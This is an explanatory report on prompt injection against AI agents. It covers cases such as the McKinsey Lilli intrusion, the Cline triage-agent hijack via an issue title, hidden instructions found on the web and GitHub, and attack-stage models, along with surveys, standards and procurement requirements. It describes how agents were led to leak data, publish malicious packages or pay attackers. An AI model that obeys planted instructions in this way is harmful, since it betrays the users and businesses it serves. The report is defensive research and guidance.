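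The reply has some merit, since customers buy the product partly because its agents cooperate. But it means no patch will protect customers who keep the default settings. AppOmni recommends requiring approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and dividing agents into small teams so that one that reads tickets can't pass tasks to one that edits them. It also recommends its own monitoring product. Separate teams are probably more dependable than approval, because people rarely caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment.

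The attacker in this demonstration already had an account inside the company. A business that lets customers or suppliers file tickets would give outsiders the same opportunity.

### What CodeWall showed at McKinsey

In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent took two hours and did not need a password.

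The agent found technical documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's functions on the open internet, and 22 of those functions didn't require a login. One of the 22 stored users' searches in a database. McKinsey's programmers had protected the values in each search against SQL injection but not the names of the fields, so the agent put its SQL in the field names and didn't have to trick a language model.

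CodeWall says the agent could access 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, and could write to the database, which held Lilli's system prompts. An intruder could therefore have changed the advice Lilli gave to consultants without changing its code, a risk that is specific to AI and arguably the most serious in this case.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data.

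The two accounts conflict less than they seem. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone not involved in the events, points out that CodeWall describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and it didn't say whether the agent had retrieved the millions of records or only counted them. It does say that live data came back, including an employee's identifier, but that is compatible with McKinsey's statement because an employee's identifier isn't client data.

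The commentary describes the flaw as credible but raises other doubts. Extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow, so full access within two hours is surprising. McKinsey invites researchers to report flaws, but the invitation doesn't necessarily permit them to explore a live database. CodeWall, which was looking for customers, had a reason to exaggerate the break-in, while McKinsey had a reason to play it down.

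Ordinary security practice would have stopped the attack. Requiring a login for every function would have kept the agent out, and storing the system prompts where the search function couldn't write to them would have limited the damage. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told readers of The Stack that the flaws were classic application-security failures that happened to reach an AI system.

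Incident databases leave out these uncertainties. The OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, states as fact that the agent gained access to 46.5 million messages and that no client data was compromised. The AI Incident Database's entry lists CodeWall's own post as a report of the incident. Anyone who counts incidents in these databases will count this demonstration along with attacks that hurt someone.

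### An attack that reached Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort the problem reports, called issues, that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, explains how an outsider could use this to take over Cline's releases:

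1. The attacker puts instructions in the title of an issue, and the sorting agent runs the attacker's code.
2. The agent has few permissions, but it shares a cache (a store of reusable files) with the process that builds new versions of Cline. The attacker's code replaces files in the cache.
3. The build process loads the altered files, which gives the attacker the keys for publishing new versions.
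4. The attacker publishes a version under Cline's name.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 but saw no action for more than five weeks. Khan published the details on 9 February in *Clinejection* (2026), which warned that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys.

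Cline's staff deleted the wrong key for npm, the public library from which programmers install Cline's command-line version, so the key they meant to delete still worked. The page they used to check showed no active keys. On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and programmers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

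Rizwan doesn't say how the intruder obtained the key. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a GitHub issue with an injection in its title.

How much harm this did is debatable. Rizwan rates the impact as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged. But OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and these users had not agreed to install it. The number of downloads may overstate the number of affected machines, because one machine can download a package several times. The intruder could also have installed a much more harmful program.

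The attack would have failed at its first step if the sorting agent could only read issues and apply labels. Cline now limits any future automation of this type to read-only access, does not use caches in processes that handle its keys, and no longer has permanent npm keys.

A reviewer who checked only the agent's listed permissions would probably have approved it, because the danger came from the shared cache. Cline's customers couldn't have fixed that, and restricting their own copy of Cline wouldn't have helped, because OpenClaw arrived through the installer. A business that waited a day before installing each update would have avoided the attack, but it would also get urgent security fixes a day late.

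### Counting hidden instructions

Researchers have also searched public places for prompt injections that strangers planted there. The researchers count attempts whether or not an AI system ever read them.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one month's archive from the public collection Common Crawl, for 3,963 telltale phrases. With some extra finds from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems. An instruction can belong to more than one of these groups:

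| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Tell it not to reuse personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these came from website owners who wanted AI systems to leave their pages alone. The promotional ones are the most relevant to the purchasing assistant, and a supplier could try them without hacking skills. They include 1,040 that praise a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review.

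Google ran a similar search in early 2026 on snapshots of two to three billion pages each. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Some attackers try to make money by planting instructions for AI agents on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can pay. In July 2026 another firm, Zscaler, described a site that offered a fake software library and had instructions for visiting agents to buy a licence with a few dollars of cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious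 websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so there is no evidence that the site took money from anyone.

The newest count, from November 2026, covers GitHub, where the Cline attack began. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, or about 16 per million items. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items.

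More than half of those few attacks targeted the agents that a project uses to sort issues, review code or test it. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first. In July 2026, someone filed an apparently normal bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy an access key to a place where a later step might reveal it.

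Two thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents. The rate of hidden text among new issues and code changes on GitHub more than doubled between June and September 2026, but these notes grew fivefold, so they probably explain much of the rise. The increase therefore doesn't show that injections doubled.

The notes are also a risk, because anyone who can comment can forge one. Across ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. The purchasing assistant would have the same weakness if it marked offers as "approved" in a document that suppliers could edit.

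Both research teams also tested whether the instructions they had found would work. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which presumably made the instruction easier to distinguish from the article. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model followed the instructions when the researchers first deleted the hidden comments. A vendor should therefore remove text that people can't see before converting a document to plain text. This costs almost nothing, but it won't stop an attacker who puts the instruction in visible text.

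### Accounts that developers have closed

Model developers also report on customers they have caught using their models to attack other people. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

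A business can learn from these reports how attackers use AI against similar companies, but not whether its own assistant is safe. The totals are also hard to interpret. A developer that improves its monitoring will close more accounts even if misuse stays the same, and criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not appear in the totals.

### Attacks with more stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injections have come to resemble malware, which works in stages, and they adapt a model that security teams use for conventional attacks:

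1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for useful data and tools.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a mailbox, archive or memory and can act again.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
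7. Action on the objective: the model steals data, sends money or does other damage.

An attack can skip stages. EchoLeak went through four stages: an email reached Copilot, got past its restrictions, stayed in the mailbox and leaked data. Reprompt went through five, including command and control, which only one other case achieved through the model alone.

According to the study's summary, at least 21 of the 36 cases passed through four or more stages. The study's table adds up to 22. The introduction gives the number as at least 15, which matches the table's figure for the latest period alone.

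| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more elaborate. The cases since 2025 tend to have more stages than the three from 2023, but the share with four or more stages rose only from 58% in 2024 to 71% afterwards. With so few cases, chance could easily explain that increase.

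More importantly, Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, and researchers get more attention for new, elaborate attacks than for simple ones. Criminals may well prefer simple attacks if those work. A business therefore can't use the figure of 21 out of 36 to estimate what share of the attacks it faces will be elaborate.

The number of stages does not measure harm either. An email that sits in an inbox counts as a stage, while the list's first case of financial loss had only three stages. In that case, in November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. This was not a typical theft, because Freysa was a public game in which players paid for a chance to talk the agent into releasing the money.

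The stages are more useful as a list of places to stop an attack. For example, command and control needs both a lasting foothold and a connection to the attacker. If the purchasing assistant starts each task with an empty memory and can't fetch unknown web pages, an attacker who fools it once can't keep giving it orders.

### What the counts leave out

The scans are best at finding careless attackers. Nakibly and Babo tried a keyword search like the one Khodayari and colleagues used on a month of GitHub text, and 116 of its 123 candidates were false alarms, often written by people discussing prompt injection. Such a search also misses attacks written in unexpected words or another language. EchoLeak's email looked like normal business correspondence, so a keyword search would probably have missed it.

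Nakibly and Babo's own method finds only hidden text. It would have missed the Cline attack, the only one here that reached a product's users, because the injection was in the publicly visible title of an issue. None of these scans can cover company mailboxes, where a dishonest supplier's offer would arrive.

A victim may not notice an attack either. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web, and a malicious email could make it send data from the inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the victim's browser and the employer's security software might have recorded nothing, because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and nobody has reported a victim, but a victim would probably not have found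 out.

Flaws also stay open while vendors work on them, and someone else may find them in the meantime.

| Case | Vendor received the report | Vendor fixed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 |
| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026, but one exposed key still worked on 17 February |
| Lilli | 1 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 |

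Lilli had been running for more than two years when CodeWall's agent gained access, so the flaw may have existed long before anyone reported it. A statement that investigators found no evidence of other intruders is reliable only if their logs would have recorded an earlier intrusion.

Businesses that discover a loss often have good reasons not to disclose it unless the law requires a report. Researchers, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize the flaws they find. AppOmni, Varonis and CodeWall all sell security products, and publicity about a flaw helps them advertise. Public cases therefore overrepresent clever demonstrations against well-known products relative to routine losses at ordinary companies.

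The effect on the number of known attacks can be large. Suppose that attackers succeed against 100 businesses in a year, one in five of those businesses notices, and one in ten of those that notice goes public. The public would hear of two cases. If better monitoring let two in five notice, the public would hear of four, even though the number of successful attacks had stayed the same.

To estimate risk, a buyer would need both a complete list of incidents and a measure of how much people use these systems. Ten thefts would be much more alarming among ten thousand assistants than among ten million. Vendors rarely publish how many documents their agents read or how many actions they take. The GitHub study comes closest, with a count of all the items it searched, but it doesn't record how many of them an agent read.

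A buyer also cannot assume that GitHub's rate of one attack per 3.3 million items applies to its own system. At that rate, a manufacturer whose assistant reads 50,000 attachments a year would expect one attack every 66 years. Its actual risk may be higher, because every supplier that sends an offer wants to win the contract, while most GitHub items come from people with nothing to gain from an injection.

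## What surveys, standards and certificates establish

Surveys could fill some of the gaps that incident reports leave, because they also reach businesses that nobody has attacked. Most surveys on AI security are small, though, and many of their sponsors sell security products.

SandboxAQ, which sells security software, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the European Union. According to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025), 79% of organisations used AI in production, but only 28% had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. The headline's 6% had a comprehensive "AI-native" security strategy. The 28% figure is more useful because a company can restrict its agents tightly without calling that an AI-native strategy.

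Cisco, which sells security products, found that at the start of 2025, 83% of the organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy AI agents and 29% felt ready to do so securely. The second figure measures confidence, and a company that has never tested its agents may feel readier than one that has.

Surveys disagree widely about how often attacks happen. *The governance gap*, by the investment firm Georgian, reports a survey of 252 technical decision-makers. Of these, 14% said their organisations had experienced a prompt injection or jailbreak in the past 12 months, 17% a data leak and 40% an invented answer that caused a business error. In a survey of 500 security practitioners and decision-makers by Traceable by Harness, a security vendor, prompt injection ranked first among attacks on AI systems at 76%, according to Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge*.

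The two surveys probably counted different things. A security specialist may count every attempt as an attack, while a technical manager may remember only those that caused trouble. Georgian's question is clearer, so its 14% is the better figure for incidents that companies know about.

Measurements of real systems avoid some of these problems. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data collected from production environments, which can reveal a setting that a manager has forgotten. But such data show only how companies have configured their systems, and an attacker may still get past a control that is switched on.

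### Where the 73% and 34.7% figures come from

Many articles state that audits found prompt injection flaws in 73% of AI systems in production. They disagree about who did the audits:

- Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* credits OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks.
- SoftwareSeni's *Prompt injection in production* credits Cisco.
- ENERGENAI, whose security analyst is itself an AI agent, credits OWASP's 2026 list. Its article was online by March 2026, but OWASP published that list in August.
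- Hive Security credits OWASP with assessments made in 2025. OWASP's 2025 list came out in November 2024.

The entry on prompt injection in that list (OWASP, 2024) contains no figure for how common the flaw is. Neither Cisco's summary of its 2026 report nor Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which covers the same report, mentions the 73% figure. Vectra AI and SoftwareSeni give no sample size and don't explain what counted as a flaw.

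No original study for the figure is known, so buyers should disregard it. SoftwareSeni also quotes 73.2% as the attack success rate in controlled studies before researchers added layers of defence. Someone may have confused that rate with the share of systems that are vulnerable, but this is a guess.

The second figure, that only 34.7% of organisations have dedicated defences against prompt injection, does have a source. VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* describes a survey in which VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisations had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection", and 34.7% said yes.

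The other 65.3% answered no or couldn't confirm it. VentureBeat reports the two groups together, so it's unclear how many organisations definitely had no such product. Some people presumably skipped the question, since 34.7% can't come from exactly 100 answers but could come from 34 out of 98. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

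The survey question asked about purchases, so a manufacturer that had written its own filter, or had stopped its assistant from emailing strangers, would have to answer no. One that had bought a weak detector could answer yes, although adaptive attacks usually got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The 34.7% therefore measures purchases of one kind of product. ENERGENAI reports injection defences at 67% of teams, nearly twice that share.

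Other figures have changed meaning in the same way. SoftwareSeni gives $4.88 million as IBM's estimate of the average cost of an AI breach. Aona's *AI Security Statistics 2026* notes that IBM's 2025 average, $4.44 million, covers breaches of every type, not just AI breaches.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* has ranked prompt injection first in every edition since 2023. The earlier rankings came mainly from expert judgement, though vendors often cite the top ranking as evidence that injection is the most common problem.

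For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked that judgement against incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but only twelfth when ranked by incidents. Hundreds of experts contributed to the edition, but RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), by one of the people behind the list, puts the number of practitioners surveyed at about 29, so injection's first place depends heavily on a small group.

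The team used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with both moderate agreement and agreement no better than chance.

Injection may rank low among the incidents for either of two reasons. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). RockCyber argues that the databases are poorly suited to injections, because they record flaws in particular versions of a product, while an injection often has no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. For example, ServiceNow told Costello that its agents had behaved as intended.

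Invicti concludes from the low count that the defences are working. The data can't support that, because attacks nobody noticed would produce the same count.

The results also depend on which incidents are chosen. Two months before the list appeared, OWASP published a separate report on AI agents, based on recorded flaws, vendor advisories and breaches. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers that report but opens with a compromised software package. In March 2026, programmers downloaded a backdoored version of LiteLLM, which connects agents to language models, nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

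Comparing the August list's vote and incident rankings is more useful than knowing which risk came first. "Excessive agency", giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third and ranked similarly in the vote and the incidents. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incidents, which fits Georgian's finding that invented answers caused more reported incidents than attacks did. RockCyber recommends spending first where the two rankings agree. For the purchasing assistant, that means limiting which files it can read and whom it can email.

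### What laws and standards require

A vendor may cite the EU AI Act, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, guidance from NIST, US federal purchasing rules or the OWASP lists. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate, and most don't bind private companies.

| Document | What it asks for | Legal force | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding for high-risk systems | Start moved in July 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028 |
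| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security from design to retirement | Voluntary | Announced in January 2026 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Suggested actions for managing generative AI risks | Voluntary | Published in 2024; request for comments on agents in January 2026 |
| US federal purchasing memos | Risk management in agencies' AI contracts | Binding on agencies | 2024 memo replaced in April 2025 |
| OWASP lists | Measures against ranked risks | Voluntary | Agent list in December 2025, new LLM list in August 2026 |

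Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. It names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, and the second category is broad enough to cover many prompt injections. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to publish an attack success rate. It requires an "appropriate" level of security, which leaves room for argument about how much resistance is enough.

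The manufacturer's purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education. If the manufacturer used the same software to rank job applicants, Article 15 would probably apply. A buyer should ask about the intended use before accepting a vendor's statement that the Act does or doesn't cover its product.

Many vendors' pages give an outdated deadline for the high-risk rules. Vectra AI and SoftwareSeni both give 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body). Until the relevant date, a vendor can't truthfully claim that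 Article 15 obliges it to secure a high-risk product.

ETSI EN 304 223 gives developers and operators more practical direction. Its 13 principles include assessing threats, documenting data and prompts, testing before release and monitoring the system in use. Following them doesn't automatically satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. The Act presumes compliance only for standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for that purpose, so a vendor who claims this presumption should be able to point to the listing.

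NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) suggests actions for risks including information security. NIST's guidance for AI agents is less settled, and in January 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, asked for public input on securing them. TrendFlows reports that the request highlighted indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, and recommended least privilege. A request for comments creates no obligation, so a vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST" means little unless the vendor names the document and the actions it took.

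US federal purchasing rules bind government agencies, but private buyers can borrow from them. In *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), the White House budget office (OMB) told officials to consider asking vendors to disclose any proposed use of AI, even when the agency hadn't asked for AI. OMB replaced that memo with M-25-22 in April 2025. In December 2025 it added contract requirements on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which don't address attacks.

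OWASP's lists have no legal force either, but of these documents they are the most specific about prompt injection. In the 2026 list, OWASP advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do. A separate list, first published in December 2025, covers agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the *Agent Control Standard*, which concerns enforcing limits while an agent runs. A vendor's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" could mean that the vendor blocks forbidden actions or has only written a policy on each risk.

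### When a company must report an incident

No general law requires a company to report every prompt injection. Whether it must report one usually depends on its industry and on what the attack damaged.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The GDPR counts unauthorised access, alteration and loss as breaches, so a company that waits for confirmed theft of data, which Vectra AI describes as the trigger, may miss the deadline.

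NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers important organisations in certain sectors, including some manufacturers. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. American healthcare companies have up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their medical information.

A second EU Digital Omnibus would amend both the GDPR and NIS2, and it was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as those that badly harm someone's health or disrupt critical infrastructure.

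Suppose a doctored offer makes the purchasing assistant email competitors' prices to a stranger. If the email contains no personal data and NIS2 doesn't cover the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have no legal duty to tell a regulator, though its contracts may require it to tell the suppliers. Public records will therefore miss some serious commercial leaks even if every company obeys the law.

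### What auditors examine

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

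For example, the vendor of the purchasing assistant might require a second employee to approve every change to the system prompt. For a Type 2 report, the auditor could pick a sample of changes and check that each was approved. This would be good evidence that one employee can't secretly rewrite the prompt, but it wouldn't show what the assistant does when a supplier's offer contradicts the prompt.

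A SOC 2 report may exclude the vendor's suppliers, even one as important as the model developer, so the buyer has to check which companies and products it covers. The auditor tests controls that the company itself has described. ServiceNow's agents followed their documented defaults when Costello misused them, so an audit against that documentation might have found nothing wrong.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a vendor could identify prompt injection as a threat, record why it accepts the remaining risk and keep its certificate, even if a determined attacker would usually succeed.

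Neither document requires a measured attack success rate. A SOC 2 auditor may see that the vendor commissioned a penetration test, in which authorized specialists try to break into a system. But the buyer would need the test report to learn what the testers attacked and how often they succeeded.

The term "AI audit" has no fixed meaning. One firm may review policies, while another spends two weeks attacking the finished product with doctored documents. Only the second kind of audit can measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate, like the rates developers publish, depends on the attackers' skill and the number of attempts.

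The security consultancy Cobalt has published some of the best data from real tests. CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) reports that 32% of the flaws Cobalt found in AI systems were high-risk, compared with 13% in its security tests generally. These percentages are shares of the flaws found, not of the systems tested. Cobalt's clients had also chosen to pay for a test, so their systems may not be typical.

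Cobalt's clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI flaws, the lowest share for any type of application it tested. A vendor can truthfully advertise a recent penetration test while most of the serious problems it found remain unfixed, so a buyer learns much more from a retest.

### Whether certificates reduce incidents

There appears to be no published study showing that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or products that follow an AI security standard, have fewer AI incidents. Such a study would be difficult for the same reasons that public incident counts are unreliable.

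One widely quoted statistic looks like evidence for controls. IBM and the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Aona reports that 13% had a breach involving AI models or applications, and that 97% of those (about 76 of 78 organisations) had no access controls for AI.

The missing number is how many of the other 522 organisations also lacked the controls. Two hypothetical cases show why it matters:

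| Share of the other 522 without controls | AI breaches among organisations without controls | AI breaches among organisations with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | About 13% |
| 50% | 23% | Less than 1% |

The 97% figure fits both cases, though the controls make no visible difference in the first and look extremely effective in the second. Even the second case wouldn't prove that the controls prevented breaches, since companies that restrict AI access may be more careful in other ways. Georgian, whose survey asked about both protections and incidents, also cautions that its results don't show that one caused the other.

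The evidence is somewhat better for ordinary cybersecurity. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may have other causes, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt the controls. But the controls include installing software updates quickly and restricting who can log in, which block well-understood attacks.

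That evidence applies fairly directly to the ordinary software around a model. For example, a required login would have kept CodeWall's agent out of McKinsey's Lilli without relying on a language model's judgement. The evidence also somewhat supports limiting an agent's access, because a stolen password or a successful injection does less damage when the account can reach less. It barely supports claims about how well a model recognises malicious text, since updates and login rules don't change how the model reads a supplier's offer.

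Insurers may be best placed to fill the gap. They could record which AI controls their customers use and how many documents the customers' AI agents read, then compare claims between similar companies. The results would still miss attacks that nobody noticed, but they would include companies without losses, which IBM's sample leaves out.

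## What a business should require of a vendor

No law, standard or certificate sets a maximum attack success rate, so the manufacturer has to decide what proof it needs before the purchasing assistant reads real offers. Asking for documents isn't enough. TAIRC, an AI evaluation research group, points out in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* that a buyer can receive hundreds of pages from a vendor and still not know which model and configuration produced the results.

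The vendor should start by supplying a dated record of the exact system on offer: the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguard classifiers and fallback. A test result is useful only if the buyer can match it to that record.

### Ten requirements

The table shows the type of support for each requirement. "Experimental" means controlled tests bear directly on the requirement. "Incidents" means it would have prevented or limited a failure in a real product, even one that only researchers demonstrated. "Analogy" means it works in ordinary software or purchasing and probably carries over to generative AI.

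| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Proof to ask for | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rates by product surface (documents, browser, code) and number of attempts | A good average hides a weak setting | Rates for the finished product at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with safeguards on and off | Experimental, strong |
| Recent adaptive testing by outsiders | A defence stops known attacks but not new ones | Tester, date, configuration, attempts allowed and every scenario broken | Experimental, strong |
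| Least privilege by default | One successful attack reaches the whole archive | A fresh installation, with a list of everything it can read, change and contact | Incidents; analogy with staff accounts |
| Limits enforced outside the model | The model obeys a hostile document | A live demonstration in which software refuses forbidden actions | Experimental, but mostly against static attacks |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The agent deletes data or commits the company to an order | The approval screen, and the share of planted bad requests that reviewers caught | Incidents; experimental evidence is discouraging |
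| Complete logs | Nobody notices an attack or can trace it | Staff reconstruct a staged leak from the logs alone | Incidents |
| Notice of model and safeguard changes | The system in use is no longer the one the buyer tested | Contract deadlines and a dated list of past changes | Incidents and experimental |
| Incident notice and repair times | A known flaw stays open | Contract deadlines and the dates for past flaws | Incidents for the need, analogy for the deadlines |
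| Conventional software security | A missing login or a stolen publishing key exposes customers | A penetration test report and the retest | Incidents; analogy, with some insurance data |
| A tested way to switch off or fall back | The service disappears or misbehaves | A timed drill, and test results for the substitute model | Incidents; experimental for weak fallbacks |

Human approval has the weakest evidence behind it. People missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a vendor that relies on approval should show that its own reviewers do better. One way to test them is to plant ten bad requests among the routine ones during a trial period and count how many they reject.

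Several of these proofs are demonstrations because a demonstration is harder to fake than a policy. For example, the buyer's engineer can test the limits outside the model by bypassing the model and sending the harness a request to email an unknown address. The harness should block the request every time because the rule is fixed, so a single failure reveals a defect. The engineer can therefore learn more from a few dozen well-chosen requests than from thousands of conversations with the model.

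Least privilege can make a product awkward to use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers let users grant one-time access to sensitive data, but that withdrawing permissions after each task works poorly for recurring tasks. The manufacturer could let the assistant keep its permission to read new offers but require new approval each time it opens past contracts.

### What an attack rate has to state

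Two testers can attack the same model with the same method and report very different success rates, depending on how they judge success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that also scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team read the 50 selected answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

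The number of attempts mattered as much. On one model, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 responses scored 32 percentage points higher than a fictional-scenario attack allowed only one. When each was limited to five responses, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The team had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

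Without any jailbreak, Llama 2, a model from 2023, answered none of the 50 requests when the team asked each one once. When the team asked each one 100 times in the same words, the stricter judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Current models are much better, but a vendor that tests each attack only once can still miss this kind of failure.

Anthropic has published browser attack results in a format that other vendors could copy. It gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported attack success rates for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A buyer can see that the old safeguards added almost no protection. Because the rates are shares of all attacks, the buyer would still need to ask in how many environments at least one attack worked.

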